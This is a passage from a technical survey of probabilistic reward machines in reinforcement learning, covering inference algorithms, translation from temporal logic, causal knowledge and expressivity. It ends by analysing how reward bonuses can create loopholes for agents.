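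The printed algorithm also samples the hypothesis machine's transitions independently of the environment, so the machine's state may not match what happened. This is harmless in the coffee task, where the random transition comes at the end. In a task like the warehouse, a real delivery could fail while the hypothesis machine moved to "delivered", and the agent would stop trying. Since the hypothesis is reward-deterministic, the algorithm could instead move it to the state that fits the observed reward.

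### The convergence theorem

Suppose that a probabilistic machine $H$ with $k$ states encodes the reward function, and that every episode has at least $k^2+1$ steps. Let $H_n$ be the hypothesis at the $n$-th equivalence query. Dohmen and colleagues state that, with probability 1 as $n$ grows:

1. If the environment can produce every label sequence, $H_n$ converges to $H$ or an equivalent machine.
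2. Otherwise, the product of the environment with $H_n$ converges to its product with $H$.

The second case is enough for finding a policy. If no cell is both an office and a decoration, the agent can never learn what effect the label $\{o,d\}$ would have, but it doesn't need to because that label never occurs.

The proof relies on the convergence result of Tappler and colleagues. Their learner explores at random, so the proof starts each query with a long period of nearly random exploration to match. The theorem gives no bound on the number of episodes, and it describes a version of the algorithm that never stops making queries.

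Two of the theorem's conditions also need correcting. Tappler and colleagues' result covers models whose observations reveal the state, so the theorem must assume that a finite reward-deterministic machine exists. No such machine describes the coffee machine that replaces weak coffee, although a small probabilistic one describes it exactly.

An episode length of $k^2+1$ is too short in the second case because it doesn't depend on the size of the map. For a four-state machine, it is 17 steps. If the office is 30 steps from the coffee machine, the agent never makes a delivery within an episode, so it can't learn the reward for one. A safe length must also grow with the number of environment states.

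### Experiments on small tasks

Dohmen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. They tested the algorithm only on small tasks, where it consistently learned the machines in under a minute on an ordinary laptop. In the coffee task, it returned the four-state machine with estimated probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09. The true values are 0.9 and 0.1.

The algorithm's run time grew exponentially with the number of machine states but only linearly with the number of transitions. The size of the environment hardly mattered if every label could occur in every environment state, for instance because labels described the agent's actions. The algorithm performed poorly when a larger environment made some labels very unlikely.

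Dohmen and colleagues trace this failure to the test for differences, under which a history without data is compatible with everything. In the office gridworld, the coffee machine and the office are not adjacent, so $\{o\}$ never comes directly after $\{c\}$. The corresponding cell stays empty however long the agent tries to fill it, and the algorithm cannot distinguish a rare sequence from an impossible one. They suggest adding a third kind of query to check whether the environment can produce a given sequence.

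### Stochastic reward machines: noise in the reward

In 2022 Corazza and colleagues published a method for rewards that vary continuously, such as market prices. A stochastic reward machine has deterministic transitions $\tau(y,\ell)$, but it draws each reward from a distribution that depends on the current state and label. In their Mining task, an agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then sell the ore at a market without stepping on a trap. One ore sells for 0.8 to 1.2 and the other for 0.9 to 1.3.

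Some probabilistic reward machines can be converted into stochastic reward machines. When a machine encodes a reward function in Dohmen and colleagues' sense, the rewards at different steps are independent given the labels. If the machine is also reward-deterministic, any two states that the same labels can lead to must have the same future rewards. Merging these states gives a stochastic reward machine with no more states than the original. For the coffee task, the merged machine has three states: no coffee, carrying coffee and finished. Random transitions are necessary when one reward carries information about later ones, as in the warehouse, or when no finite reward-deterministic machine exists.

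Corazza and colleagues' inference algorithm, SRMI, requires a known bound $\varepsilon$ on how far a reward can be from its mean. The agent trains with QRM on the current hypothesis until it meets a reward that lies more than $\varepsilon$ from the predicted mean. SRMI first tries to fix the hypothesis by changing the means. If that fails, it asks a constraint solver for a new machine with one state, then two, and so on until one fits. For each candidate size, the solver looks for values of three kinds of variable:

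- $d_{y,\ell,y'}$ is true if label $\ell$ takes the machine from $y$ to $y'$;
- $s_{w,y}$ is true if the label sequence $w$ takes the machine to $y$;
- $m_{y,\ell}$ is the mean reward for label $\ell$ in state $y$.

The machine must begin in its initial state and have exactly one next state for each state and label. For every label sequence $w\ell$ in the counterexamples, with last reward $r$, the solver also enforces

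$$s_{w,y} \wedge d_{y,\ell,y'} \Rightarrow s_{w\ell,y'}, \qquad s_{w,y} \Rightarrow |m_{y,\ell} - r| \le \varepsilon$$

SRMI then sets each transition's mean reward to the midpoint between the lowest and highest rewards observed on it, which suits symmetric noise. According to the SRMI paper, the method can be extended to asymmetric noise.

SRMI provably converges to a machine with the correct mean rewards, and so to an optimal policy, if any two reward distributions that fit in the same window of width $2\varepsilon$ have the same mean. The coffee task violates this assumption. Its delivery rewards range from 0 to 1, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5, and a one-state machine with a mean reward of 0.5 is consistent with every reward the agent can observe. SRMI would accept that machine, which gives the agent no reason to fetch coffee. Dohmen and colleagues' method can learn this task but cannot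 handle continuous prices, because it counts how often each exact reward occurs.

The experiments compared SRMI with two other methods over ten runs each. JIRP, from Xu and colleagues' work on joint inference, assumes noise-free rewards. A baseline repeats each surprising episode several times, averages the rewards and then infers a deterministic machine. In Mining, where the baseline used 20 repeats, SRMI reached an optimal policy faster than the baseline, while JIRP timed out as it built ever larger machines to fit the noise.

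In the second task, Harvest, the agent must plant, water, harvest and sell, in that order, while the field's condition changes at random. The same run rarely happens twice, so the baseline got stuck trying to collect five repeats. JIRP timed out again, but SRMI learned the optimal policy. All three methods did equally well on noise-free versions of the tasks.

### When the labels are noisy or missing

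Prob-IRM, Parac and colleagues' method for noisy labels, records whether each history reached the goal, a dead end or neither, and passes the histories to ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples. Each example has a penalty, and ILASP looks for the rules with the lowest total of rule length and penalties for unexplained examples. It can therefore ignore a doubtful history if explaining it would take too many extra rules. Prob-IRM learns a new machine whenever the agent produces a history that the current machine probably misclassifies.

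Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines replace labels with conditions on the environment's observations, written directly on the edges. Their LSRM algorithms infer these machines during training. The agents learned optimal policies in finite environments and good but suboptimal ones in infinite environments. One learned machine went to a different state from the true one after the final reward. Every episode ended at that point, so no data could have corrected the difference.

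### Inferring a machine from an agent's behaviour

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how to recover a deterministic reward machine by observing an expert's actions but not its rewards. The expert knows the machine's state. The observer knows the environment, the labels, and how likely the expert is to take each action in each cell after each label sequence. The expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, so every action has some chance of being taken and the optimal policy is unique.

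If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two different label sequences, those sequences must have led to different machine states. The algorithm turns each such pair of sequences into a constraint and searches for the smallest machine that satisfies all the constraints. A standard method then finds rewards that make the expert's policy optimal.

Shehab and colleagues prove that sequences of up to $|X|k^2$ labels are enough, where $k$ is an upper bound on the number of machine states. When the true machine and a candidate run side by side in the environment, they have at most $|X|k^2$ combined states, so any longer run visits some combined state twice. Cutting out the loop between the two visits gives a shorter run that ends in the same combined state. Therefore, if the candidate is wrong, a run within this bound is enough to expose the error.

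In practice, much shorter sequences can suffice. For a patrol task with 16 cells and four machine states, the bound is 256, but sequences of up to six labels identified the machine. The solver found six solutions, which differed only in the names of the states.

In their last example, a robot has to stack blocks in arrangement $a$ and then in $b$ without passing through $d$. It earns 1 on every later step if it succeeds, but if it passes through $d$, it gets 0.2 and then nothing more. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it moves at random, and an observer who sees only its behaviour cannot tell success from failure. More than 1,000 four-state machines fit that behaviour, and so does a three-state machine.

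*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) removes the labels too. The observer sees only which cells the expert visited and how it acts after each path, and must infer both the labelling function and the machine. The same bound of $|X|k^2$ holds for paths. On the patrol task, the algorithm recovered both the machine and the division of the cells into rooms, up to renaming.

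The drawback is the number of comparisons. Paths of up to nine steps gave 414 million pairs that had to lead to different states, which took about 25 GB to store. An active version queries pairs of paths on which roughly half of the remaining candidate machines disagree, so that one answer can eliminate half of them. It needed 0.29 million pairs, even with paths of up to 13 steps, and took about 59 minutes compared with two hours. With the larger of two sample sizes, it converged to the correct solutions in 96.6% of 30 trials. Choosing pairs at random left an average of 378 candidates.

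Both methods assume that the observer knows the expert's action probabilities exactly. With recorded demonstrations, the observer would have to estimate them.

### Which machines data can tell apart

*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) studies when data from a fixed policy can distinguish two candidate models. It covers regular decision processes, in which past actions and observations determine the state of a hidden automaton. If rewards count as observations, an environment combined with a reward-deterministic machine is a regular decision process, so the paper's results apply to such machines.

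Suppose that breaking a decoration ends the task under one candidate machine and has no effect under another. A policy that never touches a decoration produces the same data under both, and Murjani and Patel prove that a Bayesian learner's relative odds for the two then never change. A machine that Velasquez and colleagues built from 10,000 runs of an optimal coffee-delivery policy had a similar gap. It showed that some deliveries fail but had no transitions for decorations, because the policy avoids them.

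Visiting every machine state is also not enough to identify the machine. In one of Murjani and Patel's examples, one model of a maze stores a cue and reveals it if the agent runs down a corridor, while a rival model has no memory. An agent that always waits passes through every memory state of the first model, but its data can never distinguish the two models.

The PEC algorithm runs the two candidate models side by side and looks for a reachable pair of states where some action has different outcome probabilities. If one exists, it returns the shortest experiment that would distinguish the candidates. PEC checked about a million pairs of states in under five seconds. It requires the policy to have the same set of possible actions at every step, and it compares two given models rather than searching for one.

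If a probabilistic reward machine is not reward-deterministic, even unlimited experiments with labels and rewards cannot always determine its structure. In the coffee task, every reward sequence has the same probability under the five-state machine as under the four-state one, so these experiments cannot show whether the random outcome is decided at the coffee machine or at the office.

An expert's behaviour might settle that question. If the expert can see that its coffee is weak and can replace it, it will sometimes stay for a second cup and sometimes leave, after exactly the same labels. But the method of Shehab and colleagues assumes that each label sequence always leads to the same machine state, which is not true here. An extension would have to treat the machine state as hidden and estimate how often each outcome occurs.

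An observer can also learn little from behaviour about randomness that does not affect the expert's choices. The four-state coffee machine, which gives a reward of 1 for 90% of deliveries, has the same optimal policy as a deterministic machine that gives 0.9 for every delivery, so an observer who never sees the rewards cannot tell the two apart.

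## Writing a machine by hand, from logic or from language

A designer who knows what the agent should do can draw the machine, translate it from a formula, or have a language model write it, rather than infer it from rewards or behaviour. In each case, someone still has to connect the propositions to the environment and choose the probabilities.

### From an intention to a machine

In the coffee-or-soda task from Corazza and colleagues, the agent earns a reward of 1 for bringing good coffee or soda to the office and 0.1 for bringing bad coffee. The map is a 5-by-5 grid with walls and one-way doors.

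The designer first chooses the propositions. The labels must preserve whatever affects the reward, so the task needs propositions for coffee ($c$), soda ($s$) and the office ($o$). The grid also contains a flower pot ($f$), where the agent gets stuck. The reward does not depend on $f$, but the proposition becomes useful later.

The designer then needs a labelling function. In a simulator, this can be a few lines of code that compare the agent's position with a list of coordinates. A robot with a camera needs a trained classifier, whose errors can make the agent lose track of the machine's state.

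The designer then draws the states. As in L*, two situations need separate states if some continuation distinguishes them. Good coffee and soda both earn 1 at the office, so if the agent keeps its first drink, one state could represent both. Corazza and colleagues draw them separately, which gives five states: *none*, *good*, *bad*, *soda* and *finished*.

The number of states can grow quickly when the agent may choose the order of its subtasks. If the agent must open four doors in any order, the machine needs a state for each possible set of open doors, which makes $2^4 = 16$ states. Each further door doubles the number. A designer who starts from a plan with a fixed order needs only a chain of five states, but the agent then can't choose an order that takes fewer steps.

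The designer sets the probabilities last. In the coffee-or-soda task, the 10% failure rate is exact because the people who specified it also wrote the simulated coffee machine. For a real coffee machine, the designer would need the manufacturer's failure rate, a count of past failures or a guess. Counting is slow, because Hoeffding's inequality gives the rate with 95% confidence only to within about 14 percentage points after 100 cups and about 4 after 1,000.

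A rough estimate is often enough, because the best policy may be the same over a wide range. Suppose that the agent can bring either drink to the office, soda takes one step longer and $\gamma = 0.9$. If coffee fails with probability $q$, its expected reward is $1 - 0.9q$, compared with 0.9 for soda. Coffee is better whenever $q$ is below about 11%, so guesses of 2% and 8% lead to the same policy. At the true rate of 10%, even data from 1,000 cups might not show which drink is better, but the wrong choice would lower the expected reward by only about 0.01.

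### From a formula to a machine

A designer can write the task as a formula in linear temporal logic and have a program build the machine from it. The logic adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". $\mathsf{F}\,\alpha$ means that $\alpha$ holds at some point from now on, and $\mathsf{G}\,\alpha$ means that it holds at every step from now on. $\alpha\,\mathsf{U}\,\beta$ means that $\beta$ holds at some point and $\alpha$ holds at every step before then.

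The original coffee task, "get coffee and then reach the office, without breaking a decoration on the way", becomes

$$\varphi_0 = \neg d\ \mathsf{U}\ (c \wedge \varphi_1), \qquad \varphi_1 = \neg d\ \mathsf{U}\ o$$

To turn this into a machine, the program repeatedly works out what remains to be done after each label. It uses the identity

$$\alpha\,\mathsf{U}\,\beta \;\equiv\; \beta \vee \bigl(\alpha \wedge \mathsf{X}(\alpha\,\mathsf{U}\,\beta)\bigr)$$

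where $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step". Either $\beta$ holds now, or $\alpha$ holds now and the same requirement carries over to the next step.

Suppose that the first label is $\{c\}$. The agent has coffee but is not at the office, so $\varphi_1$ remains. The alternative of fetching coffee later also remains, but any run that satisfies $\varphi_0$ also satisfies $\varphi_1$, so the program can drop it. The same steps for the other labels give:

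| Still to do | Label | Left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $\varphi_0$ | neither $c$ nor $d$ | $\varphi_0$ |
| $\varphi_0$ | $c$ and not $d$ | $\varphi_1$ |
| $\varphi_0$ | $d$ | false |
| $\varphi_1$ | neither $o$ nor $d$ | $\varphi_1$ |
| $\varphi_1$ | $o$ | true |
| $\varphi_1$ | $d$ and not $o$ | false |

Each distinct remainder becomes a machine state, and the edge into "true" gives a reward of 1. This produces the deterministic coffee machine with four states. (The table leaves out labels that contain both $c$ and $o$, which never occur on this map.) The method is general. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) note in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that reward machines can express every task written in this logic over finite sequences.

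The logic cannot express "the coffee is weak one time in ten", so the translation always produces a deterministic machine. The designer has to add probabilities afterwards. In this example, the designer splits the edge from $\varphi_0$ to $\varphi_1$ and sends 10% of its probability to a new state for weak coffee.

### Objectives over infinite runs

Some tasks never finish. A patrol robot may have to keep returning to a checkpoint $a$ forever, which the formula $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,a$ expresses. No finite run can satisfy or violate this objective, so the machine has no final edge on which to give a reward.

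Kazemi and colleagues start from a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if the run takes marked transitions infinitely often. Objectives that such automata can express are called omega-regular. Their reward machine gives a reward of 1 for each marked transition, and the agent maximises its average reward per step over one uninterrupted run. For this, they add three kinds of transition to the ordinary reward machine.

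*Nondeterministic transitions* let the agent choose the machine's next state. Consider $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,a$, "from some point on, $a$ always holds". No deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise this property. A nondeterministic one must at some point move to a state from which it accepts only if $a$ holds from then on. The agent chooses when to make that move, as part of its action. Kazemi and colleagues use automata for which the agent loses nothing by making these choices without seeing the future. Every omega-regular objective has such an automaton.

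*Silent transitions* change the machine's state without a label or a move in the environment, so they can let the agent undo a commitment. Suppose the objective is for either $a$ or $\neg a$ to hold forever from some point. Without a way back, an agent that commits to $a$ can never reach the machine state for $\neg a$, and the guarantees of average-reward learning no longer apply. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset from every machine state to the initial one. They restrict the method to objectives that stay satisfied whatever finite history comes first, so a finite number of resets cannot prevent the agent from satisfying the objective.

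Resetting forever must not pay, so each reset earns a negative reward $\kappa$. If a policy resets on a fraction $p$ of steps and takes marked transitions on a fraction $q$, its average reward is

$$p\kappa + q \;\le\; p\kappa + 1 - p$$

Let $p_{\min}$ be a lower bound on $p$ among the policies that keep resetting. If $\kappa$ is below $-1/p_{\min}$, their average reward is at most $-p$, which is negative, while a policy that stops resetting earns at least 0. The argument covers only policies based on the current pair $(x,y)$. With unlimited memory, an agent could satisfy $a$ for one step and reset, then for two steps and reset, and so on. Its average reward would match that of a successful agent even though it never meets the objective.

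The bound $p_{\min}$ depends on the environment, which the agent does not know, so the designer has to tune the penalty. In the experiments, $-1$ was enough for most tasks, but one needed $-150$.

*Random transitions* are used when the agent should also collect an ordinary reward. In one example, the agent earns 1 per step for staying away from $a$, but must visit $a$ infinitely often. If it stays away for $k$ steps between visits, it averages $k/(k+2)$. This average rises with $k$, but no finite-memory policy reaches 1.

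Kazemi and colleagues add one bit to the machine. At each step, the bit switches on with probability $\beta$. While it is on, the machine reduces every reward so much that the agent hurries to the next marked transition, which switches the bit off. With $\beta = 0.01$, the bit switches on after 100 steps on average. This requires only two states, whereas a deterministic counter would need 100. A small enough $\beta$ brings the average reward within any given tolerance while the agent still meets the objective.

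This probability has a different origin from the coffee machine's failure rate. It describes nothing in the world, so the designer cannot get it wrong in the same sense, only set it too high or too low. (The paper's general definition makes the random part of the machine ignore labels, which is too narrow for a bit that a marked transition resets. Edge probabilities $\tau(y,\ell,y')$ that depend on the label do not have this problem.)

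The experiments compared the method with two earlier ones that use discounted rewards. Each method was tried with 200 random settings, and each setting was trained for 10 million steps in a single uninterrupted run. The new method had at least one successful setting on every task, while the earlier methods had none on many of the tasks. When the earlier methods could restart from the initial state, the new method was faster on a small frozen-lake grid (1 second, against 10 and 20) but slower on a larger grid (16 seconds, against about 3).

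In seven tasks with an additional ordinary reward, the agents met the main objective with probability 1. Their average reward was within 0.004 of the optimum in six tasks and 0.1 below it in the seventh.

### Adding causal knowledge

A designer often knows something about the environment that the task description leaves out. On the coffee-or-soda grid, every route from the soda to the office passes through the flower pot, so the soda is useless. QRM still has to learn this by trial and error.

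Corazza and colleagues let the designer state such facts as a temporal logic-based causal diagram. Each arrow in the diagram connects two formulas and means that, whenever the first holds, the second does too. For the soda, the arrow gives

$$\mathsf{G}\bigl(s \rightarrow (\neg o\ \mathsf{W}\ f)\bigr)$$

The operator $\mathsf{W}$ is like $\mathsf{U}$, except that $f$ never has to happen. In words, an agent that has taken soda will not reach the office before it hits the flower pot. The diagram also shows that the agent cannot reach the office after hitting the pot.

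A program turns these formulas into an ordinary automaton without rewards. Three states are enough for the formula above. The automaton starts in *clear* and moves to *pending* when it reads $s$. From there, $f$ takes it back to *clear* and $o$ takes it to *violated*, which it never leaves. If the formula is true of the environment, no real run can reach *violated*.

The method then runs the causal automaton alongside the reward machine. If $z$ is the automaton's state and $\delta$ its transition function, then

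$$\tau'\bigl((y,z),\ell,(y',z')\bigr) = \begin{cases} \tau(y,\ell,y') & \text{if } z' = \delta(z,\ell) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Rewards stay the same except on moves into *violated*, which receive a large penalty. In the coffee-or-soda task, the formula for this penalty gives $-3$.

Next, the method computes an optimistic value for each state of the combined machine, without looking at the map:

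$$v(y) = \max_{\ell} \sum_{y'} \tau(y,\ell,y')\,\bigl[\varrho(y,\ell,y') + \gamma\,v(y')\bigr]$$

This is the expected return if the agent could pick whichever label it liked at each step. The draws remain random, so the formula handles probabilistic machines directly. The penalty ensures that the best sequence of labels avoids *violated*. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the causal knowledge changes the values as follows:

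| Machine state | Without causal knowledge | With causal knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| *none* | 0.9 | 0.819 |
| *good* | 1 | 1 |
| *bad* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *soda* | 1 | 0 |

The start is now worth only what coffee offers, $0.9 \times (0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1) = 0.819$.

To get pessimistic values, the method repeats the calculation with the sign of every original reward reversed. In this task, the worst case is 0 everywhere, because the agent might never reach the office. The pessimistic calculation matters in tasks with penalties. If the only reward still possible from a state is a penalty of $-1$, its optimistic value is 0, but closing the state would hide the penalty, and the agent would not learn to avoid it.

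The method closes every state whose optimistic and pessimistic values are both 0, which means that the episode ends there. In the example, it closes *soda*. Corazza and colleagues prove that the optimal policy survives. Write $v_1$ for the optimistic value and $v_2$ for the value with reversed rewards. Every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$-v_2(y) \;\le\; V_\pi(x,y) \;\le\; v_1(y)$$

If both bounds are 0, every policy earns 0 from that state onward, so ending the episode there doesn't change any policy's return. The other changes don't affect returns either, because the causal automaton only reads labels and the new penalty applies only to moves that never happen.

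The proof assumes that the designer's knowledge is correct. If the building had a second route from the soda to the office, the method would still end the episode at the soda, and the agent would never find the route. The experiments did not test cases where the designer's knowledge was wrong.

They covered four tasks, all with some randomness in the outcome:

| Task | Chance | Causal knowledge |
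|---|---|---|
| Coffee or soda, 5-by-5 grid | coffee is bad 10% of the time | the flower pot blocks the way from the soda to the office |
| Two doors | opening a door fails 10% of the time | after door A, the agent cannot reach door B |
| Four doors in any order, 6-by-6 grid | an attempt at door B leads to door D 10% of the time | door D is a trap, so no other door can follow it |
| Keys and exits, 17-by-9 office | the usable exit works 90% of the time and otherwise the agent gets stuck | one-way doors make the other key and exit useless |

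Agents with causal knowledge learned faster than plain QRM in all four tasks, averaged over 20 runs. Corazza and colleagues give these results only as learning curves, so the size of the speed-up is hard to state.

They also added a redundant automaton that ruled nothing out but multiplied the number of machine states by five. The agent still learned the coffee-or-soda task in as few steps as before, probably because QRM updates every machine state after each step, so the extra copies learn at the same time. However, each step then takes about five times as many updates.

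### Conditions on raw measurements

The symbolic reward machines of Krug and Neider need no labelling function, because their guards are conditions on the environment state. For example, the guard for being in an office might be $5 \le h < 6$ and $5 \le v < 6$, where $h$ and $v$ are the agent's coordinates. From any machine state, each environment state must lead to exactly one next machine state, so the definition rules out random transitions.

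The drawback is that the coordinates become part of the task, so a designer who moves the coffee machine to another room has to edit the reward machine. The approach suits tasks whose conditions are naturally numerical. In one test, for example, a car must climb the right-hand hill, return to the valley at almost zero speed and then climb the left-hand hill.

Krug and Neider confirmed that when both kinds of machine describe the same task, they give identical results with the same random seeds. Their inference algorithm can also find the numbers in the guards. In a continuous office, it learned boundaries for one room that were within about 0.002 units of the true ones. The learned machine was still not exactly equivalent to the true one, because the agent could land in the narrow strips between the learned and true boundaries.

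Signal temporal logic extends such conditions over time, for example "the car ahead has been too close for ten steps". In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) use its formulas as propositions in a deterministic machine. They argue that translating a whole temporal specification into an automaton tends to produce a large, hard-to-read machine, so in their approach the designer draws a small machine by hand and uses formulas only for the events on its edges.

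One experiment compared a three-state machine with standard learning without one, over five runs each, in a gridworld where the agent must pick up a key and open a door. On the largest grid, 12 by 12, the average reward was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without it. The spread across the runs without the machine is consistent with one success and four complete failures. On the 7-by-7 grid, both methods scored 0.97. The machine also rewarded the agent for getting the key, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the temporal formulas.

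A cart-pole task from Gómez Ruiz and colleagues shows how a hand-written machine can go wrong. The agent has to balance a pole on a cart while it visits region A on the left, then moves to region B on the right and stays there. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step after the visit to A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents learned to stay on the left and receive 2 per step, for a total of about 800. The researchers added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 consecutive steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs then reached a total of about 3,000.

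Bozkurt and colleagues do translate the whole formula, including its time limits. Suppose the robot must return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting a target. Each visit starts a separate deadline, so the machine keeps a list of clocks and the share of probability that belongs to each. The agent chooses which branch to follow when the formula contains an "or". For an "and", the machine follows both branches and splits the probability equally between them.

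Although these machines contain probabilities, they make no random draws: the same observations and choices always produce the same list.

In five simulated control environments, the agent had to visit a region on the right and then one on the left without going too far in either direction. Over five training runs per method, agents with the machine learned to do this every time. Agents that relied on stored observations or a recurrent network did about as well in only one environment. When the task added a 30-step deadline for returning to the centre, the agents without the machine did much worse, while those with it still succeeded always or nearly always. The two groups also received different rewards, so the machine's memory may not explain the whole difference.

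A version with plain yes-or-no conditions succeeded about as often, but usually with smaller safety margins, so the graded probabilities seem to help mainly with robustness. The list of clocks could hold only 50 entries in these tests, and when it is full, the machine treats any new deadline as a failure.

### Tasks given in language

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* aims to let people give an agent new tasks without programming a reward or a labelling function for each one. Li and colleagues first train a classifier on correctly labelled recordings of behaviour to detect which propositions hold. The agent can then compute its own rewards by running any reward machine that uses those propositions on the classifier's output.

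Rewards are often too rare for this to work alone. The agent therefore also learns, from the same recordings, how close it is to making each proposition true or false. For $n$ propositions this takes $2n$ value functions. To estimate progress towards a guard, it takes the minimum of these values for "and" and the maximum for "or". The value of being in $x$ with the machine in $y$ is then roughly

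$$V(x,y) \approx \max_{y'} V_{\varphi}(x)\,\bigl[\varrho + \gamma\,v(y')\bigr]$$

where $\varphi$ is the guard on the edge from $y$ to $y'$, $\varrho$ is the edge's reward and $v(y')$ is a rough value for the next machine state.

These estimates can be far off. If the agent is one step from a red circle and one step from a blue triangle, the estimate puts it one step from a red triangle, even if the nearest one is ten steps away. But they only provide extra rewards for progress, in a form that does not change which policy is optimal.

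The method scored between 0.94 and 1.00 out of 1 on three tasks in a gridworld with coloured shapes. It also learned to control a simulated robot arm in a scene with two drawers and three boxes. The arm learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recording showed it handling more than one. The method's lowest score was 0.61, on a task that involved uncovering a green box and lifting it. Without the progress estimates, the method learned none of the robot tasks. Networks trained to map whole tasks directly to rewards or actions also failed on them.

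The user still has to supply a reward machine, but Li and colleagues show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 can write one from a plain English description, without training on the environment. The machine specifies the order of events precisely, although its propositions can be ambiguous. If the classifier has learned a meaning of "lifted" that differs from the user's, the agent will pursue the wrong goal even though the machine is correct.

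All the machines in this work are deterministic. Extending the value estimate to random transitions looks straightforward, since one can average over the next states that share a guard:

$$V(x,y) \approx \max_{\varphi} V_{\varphi}(x) \sum_{y'} \tau(y,\varphi,y')\,\bigl[\varrho(y,\varphi,y') + \gamma\,v(y')\bigr]$$

Finding the probabilities is harder. A user who asks for coffee will rarely mention how often the coffee machine fails, so a language model would have to get that rate from a follow-up question, from records or by guessing.

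## Comparison with hand-written reward functions

A reward machine is itself a way to write a reward function, so any comparison must first specify the alternative. The table shows three alternatives and the machine for the coffee task without decorations.

| Format | Reward | What the agent needs to track |
|---|---|---|
| Formula over the current step | 1 on arriving at the office | position |
| The same formula with added memory | a bit $m$ switches on at the coffee machine, and arriving at the office with $m$ on earns 1 | position and $m$ |
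| Program that reads the history | 1 on arriving at the office if the list of past positions includes the coffee machine | possibly the whole history |
| Reward machine | 1 on the label $\{o\}$ in the state for carrying coffee | position and machine state |

The first row is wrong because it rewards an agent that arrives without coffee. The other three are correct, and a designer can use a random draw to add weak coffee to any of them.

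The second and fourth rows are more similar than they look, because the bit $m$ and its update rule form a small reward machine, and an agent that sees $(x,m)$ faces the same kind of product MDP. In practice, a learning algorithm can read the machine's update rule from a table, whereas the rule for $m$ is usually in the simulator's code. Many of the advantages of reward machines over plain rewards come from memory, which one extra variable could also supply.

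### What each format can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied the limits of Markov reward functions. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. A reward function expresses the task if the resulting values agree with that set or ranking. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

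One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction. If the agent may start in any cell, all four policies must be optimal from every cell, so every move is optimal in every cell. Every other policy is then optimal too, including one that zigzags.

A reward machine with six states can express this task if the labels name the direction of each move. The first move takes the machine to a state for that direction. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the agent turns, and 0 forever afterwards.

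Memory does not help with another of their examples, in which the designer prefers one of two policies that differ only in how they act in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so no reward function in any format can distinguish them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes the same point about this example. It also reports that Abel and colleagues later resolved a counterexample by constructing a richer state, as a reward machine does.

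A designer who knows the environment can check whether a task needs memory. The algorithm of Abel and colleagues first computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. It does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. A linear program is then used to search for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value and all other policies a lower one. If there are none, the task has no Markovian reward in that environment. In tests on small environments, usually with four states and three actions, nearly every setting included some randomly chosen tasks that failed this check.

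Abel and colleagues left history-dependent rewards out of their analysis, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. Four possible labels per step give more than a million label sequences of length ten. A reward machine groups all of them into a few states. However, it cannot count without limit, so it cannot express "make equally many deliveries to both offices" for a run of any length. A program that reads the history can express this task with two counters, but the agent then has to track the difference between them.

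Krug and Neider discuss an earlier design by Zhou and Li that combines the two formats and lets guards and rewards be any function of the whole trajectory. They object that this makes the machine redundant, because a suitable reward function could then specify the task without it.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which Markovian rewards can express three classes of task: multi-objective tasks, risk-averse tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. A reward machine can encode risk aversion if the total has few possible values. For example, if an episode allows at most ten deliveries, eleven states can store the count. The machine can then give a reward equal to the square root of the count at the end of the episode, which makes five guaranteed deliveries better than an even chance of ten or none.

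### A bonus that the robot can collect twice

Rewards that come only at the end of a task are slow to learn from, so designers often add bonuses for progress. Suppose that a warehouse robot stands next to the pickup point, where an item is always ready, and that the delivery point is five steps beyond it. A delivery earns 1 and ends the run. To speed up learning, the designer adds 0.2 for every arrival at the pickup point. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot can do two things:

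- It can fetch the item and deliver it, for a return of $0.2 + 0.9^5 \approx 0.790$.
- It can step on and off the pickup point forever and collect the bonus on every second step, for a return of $0.2/(1 - 0.9^2) \approx 1.053$.

When a hand-written reward function rewards progress towards a delivery, the best policy can be never to deliver anything. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a common loophole of this kind, in which an agent moves in circles to collect a reward for progress.

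A smaller bonus would work, but how small depends on the map. The bonus must be below about 0.139 here, and below about 0.074 if the delivery point is eleven steps away. A designer who tested a bonus of 0.1 in the small warehouse would see no problem until the robot moved to the larger one.

A reward machine with the states *empty*, *loaded* and *delivered* can attach the bonus to the edge from *empty* to *loaded*. When the robot visits the pickup point a second time, the machine is already in *loaded*, where the pickup label earns nothing, so circling is worth only 0.2. If the task repeats, the machine returns to *empty* after each delivery, so the robot gets one bonus per delivery. A hand-written formula could do the same by giving the bonus only when the robot's load changes from empty to full.

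The loophole can reappear in either format. Suppose the robot can also drop an item, and the designer adds an edge from *loaded* back to *empty*. The robot can now pick up and drop the same item forever, for the same return of 1.053. A short program can check a machine for this kind of mistake by listing every cycle that earns a positive total without a delivery. It may also flag cycles that are impossible on the map, but it won't miss any that are possible. No general procedure can do this for an arbitrary program that reads the history.

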